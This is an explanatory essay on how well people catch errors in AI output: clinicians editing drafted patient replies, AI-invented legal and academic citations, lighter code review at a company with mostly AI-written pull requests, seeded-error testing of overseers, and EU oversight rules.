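Many American patients can message their doctors through an online portal, and several large health systems have begun using AI to draft the replies. The doctor can edit the draft, send it unchanged or ignore it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies and had primary-care doctors review them. The doctors missed some of the errors and sent some of the flawed drafts unchanged. Trials in working clinics have no list of known errors, so they can't measure missed errors this way, but they show how doctors use the drafts.

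*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several such trials. In one, staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In another, staff used 17.5% of drafts at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that included nurses, but sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. In a third, doctors given drafts spent longer reading than colleagues without them. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance.

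This suggests that the doctors weren't approving drafts blindly. But a doctor can rewrite a stiff opening and still leave a wrong dose in the next sentence, so the amount of editing doesn't measure how many errors remain. The doctors also chose which drafts to use, and may have ignored the worst ones. That choice matters for safety because, in a simulated study in the same review, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

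Checking can work well when the checker already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor can compare such a note with a fresh memory of the appointment. Omissions are harder to notice, because a note that leaves out an allergy may contain no wrong words. Time is also a problem, as clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

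### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case against an airline, two lawyers filed a document that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually citations. The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a software vendor, reports 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United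 States.

In each of these cases, whoever filed the document let an invented citation through, and then an opponent, a judge or someone else noticed it. The list leaves out citations that nobody caught, so the rise could come from more invented citations, more suspicious judges, or both. The list also includes people who represented themselves, so not all of the missed citations were missed by professionals.

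### Invented citations in research papers

Invented citations can get through peer review, even though it gives several more chances to catch them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports such citations in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from EMNLP 2025.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) looked for invented references in computing education research. The researchers checked 464 candidate references by hand and confirmed that 30, in 14 papers, were invented. One of these references listed several prominent scholars as co-authors, although they had written nothing together that year. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The researchers counted only references they could verify as invented, so the real totals may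 be higher.

These independent counts are more trustworthy than those from companies that sell detectors, which benefit from making the problem look large. One such company, GPTZero, reported 100 invented citations in 53 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, about 1% of the 4,841 it scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses those citations, relies on GPTZero's own staff for the judgement that each one was invented. (Charlotin also offers a reference checker, but the entries in his list depend on court rulings.)

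Three to five reviewers had read each of the 53 papers. But reviewers who focus on a paper's argument may not look up any of its references, in which case adding reviewers makes little difference.

The 53 papers show that reviewers miss invented citations, but not how often, because nobody knows how many papers with invented citations they caught. With 53 missed, reviewers would have caught about 9% of such papers if they had caught five, and about 90% if they had caught 500. Dividing 53 by the number of published papers gives the share of publications with a known invented citation, not the share of such papers that reviewers miss. The share of publications can rise because authors invent more citations, even if reviewers catch the same proportion as before.

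### A company that doubled its output

Programming leaves better records than most office work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' productivity within a year. The measure of productivity was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted.

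The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored. Output reached 2.09 times its level in early 2025, while review changed like this:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
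| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

#### Did review hold up?

The stable revert rate is the best evidence that reviewers didn't let many more bad changes through, because developers should then have had to undo more of them. After an AI-authored change, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same amount, so they weren't disproportionately busy with repairs. When people did review AI-authored changes, they seem to have paid attention. After the June announcement, these changes received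 about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

But review clearly became lighter for the average change. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. If the 89% in the table also held in early 2025, the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold. The number of changes with a human comment grew by about two-thirds, so reviewers weren't doing less work, but the total number of changes grew faster. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

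Both interpretations can be true, because lighter review doesn't have to let more bugs through. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the unreviewed changes may have been safe. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

The evidence that review became lighter is stronger than the evidence that quality held up. Merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because a company that approved everything would have a perfect merge rate. Reverts are more informative, but they happen only after someone notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. Undiscovered security holes don't cause reverts, and neither does code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but acknowledge that they can't rule out slower damage.

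They also warn that the findings come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. But human comments per thousand lines of code were falling.

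*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones, even though projects merged them faster. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people review code, unless the changes are similar in size and difficulty.

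### Why an overseer misses a bad output

Employers need to know why checking fails before they can improve it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI systems. An overseer can miss an inaccurate or unfair output because they have trouble telling it from an acceptable one (a low d′) or because they need strong evidence before they flag a problem (a high criterion).

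Suppose an AI system scores job applicants, and the manager overseeing it never changes a score. The manager may be unable to tell good scores from bad ones, in which case training or a better view of the applications could help. Or the manager may notice bad scores but hesitate to overrule the system because each objection delays hiring. Training the manager to recognise errors won't fix that, but allowing time for objections might.

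Unfair outputs are especially hard to detect one at a time. A manager may find one applicant's low score reasonable, and discover only by comparing several hundred scores that the system marks down everyone who has taken parental leave.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and lists being able to detect relevant cues as one condition for successful monitoring. If a hiring system displays only a number, even an alert manager has no cues for spotting an error.

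*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also points out that developers often build AI systems to make better decisions than human experts, yet organisations then ask those experts to catch the systems' mistakes. The paper cites cases in which human operators did identify errors, but this tension is a reason to test overseers instead of assuming that they will notice mistakes.

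### Fake guns and flying squirrels

Airports have tested their security officers for decades. The officers inspect X-ray images of bags and are prone to miss weapons because they so rarely see one. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that occasionally displayed a fictional gun or other threat and recorded the officer's response, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Many airports worldwide now use this method, called *threat image projection*.

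The fake threats are seeded errors that appear during normal work, so they both measure the hit rate and counteract the low-prevalence effect. They also give officers feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. To limit fatigue, EU rules allow officers to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time.

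An employer could do the same with AI output. If 20 of 1,000 drafts contain errors, adding 89 drafts with planted errors would raise the share with errors from 2% to 10% and increase the amount of reading by about 9%. The software would have to prevent any planted error from leaving the company.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the threats projected onto X-ray images look artificial, which could make the method less effective. Officers might learn to recognize signs of the projection rather than the threats themselves.

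Axon's Draft One uses AI to turn the audio from a police officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and swears to. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, describes an option that deliberately inserts silly sentences into the draft, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. According to an interview in *Reporting Live*, officers have to remove these errors before they can submit the report.

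Planting an absurd error in a draft report, such as a flying squirrel, is a good test of whether the officer read it, but a poor test of whether the officer would notice a plausible error, such as the wrong man holding the knife. To test that, the software would have to plant plausible errors, which are much more dangerous if the officer misses one. Axon's chief executive said that most police agencies wouldn't use even the option that plants absurd errors.

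### Deciding what to check and when to stop

When there is too much output to check, people can check the riskiest part of it. Suppose a team can carefully review 200 of 1,000 outputs and catches 70% of the flaws in whatever it reviews. The 1,000 include 100 risky outputs, such as changes to a payment system, with ten flaws among them. The other 900 also contain ten flaws:

| What the team reviews | Flawed outputs reviewed | Flaws caught |
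|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 4 | about 3 |
| All 100 risky ones and 100 of the others at random | about 11 | about 8 |

The random part still matters because the team could be wrong about what is risky, and it won't find out if it never reviews ordinary outputs. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer review.

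Catching a flaw does no good if the reviewer can't act on it. A reviewer who needs a director's permission to block a release will probably block fewer releases, and may eventually stop looking for flaws. The authority to stop a system is most useful if the organisation has agreed beforehand what should trigger a stop, such as two serious errors in one day, so that the reviewer doesn't have to argue the case under pressure.

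### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used to select job applicants. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
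- ignore or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems with uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

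Checking whether a system has a stop button is easy, but checking whether an overseer would know when to press it is much harder. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and tests with real overseers that take a lot of resources. One way to run such a test would be to plant errors in the AI's output and count how many the overseer catches. An overseer who approves nine out of ten planted errors isn't providing effective oversight, even if the paperwork is complete.

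### What software can check instead

People can leave some checks to software. It can look up every reference in a legal filing in a few minutes, while a person may get bored partway through a long list.

A person still has to check the citations that automated tools flag. GPTZero's tool flagged citations it couldn't find, but its staff then had to separate invented ones from obscure real ones. In *Testing Our Foundations*, only 30 of the 464 candidates were verifiably invented. A citation to a real case can also misrepresent what the case says. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists seven misrepresentations of case law as well as the fabricated decisions, and someone has to read the cited case to find a misrepresentation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule that covers both problems by requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are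 accurately cited". It also cites research in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

#### Records of where something came from

A *provenance record* documents how an item was made and what happened to it afterwards. For example, a camera can attach a digital signature to a photograph, and an editing program can log later changes. If the record is trustworthy, people don't have to judge the photograph's origin from details such as skin texture. But the record can't show that a caption is true, and a photograph without a record may still be genuine.

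Records can also show how well people check. If a police department kept the AI system's original draft, it could compare the draft with the final report and the video, then count the errors the officer corrected and missed. But Draft One doesn't store the original. According to Stanley, an Axon executive said this was by design, to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for customers. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that people need to know which parts the AI system wrote before they can judge whether officers correct its errors.

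#### Tests and proofs

Tests can replace inspection where someone can say in advance what the right output is, but they cover only the inputs someone tries. A *machine-checked proof* can cover every input. The programmer states exactly what a program must do, and software checks every step of an argument that the program always does it. For `count_pages`, the statement could be that the function always returns the smallest number of pages with room for every item. The original version returns three pages for ten items when two are enough, so any attempted proof would fail the check, even if nobody had thought to test ten items.

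Writing a proof takes more work than writing a few tests, but an AI system can write both the program and the proof. The checker rejects any invalid step, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the system or follow the argument. The reviewer still has to read the statement being proved very carefully. The statement here requires zero pages for zero items, which is wrong if the website should show an empty page. If the statement for the insurance function requires dividing the annual premium by 365, the checker will accept a valid proof even though the function charges the wrong amount in a leap year.
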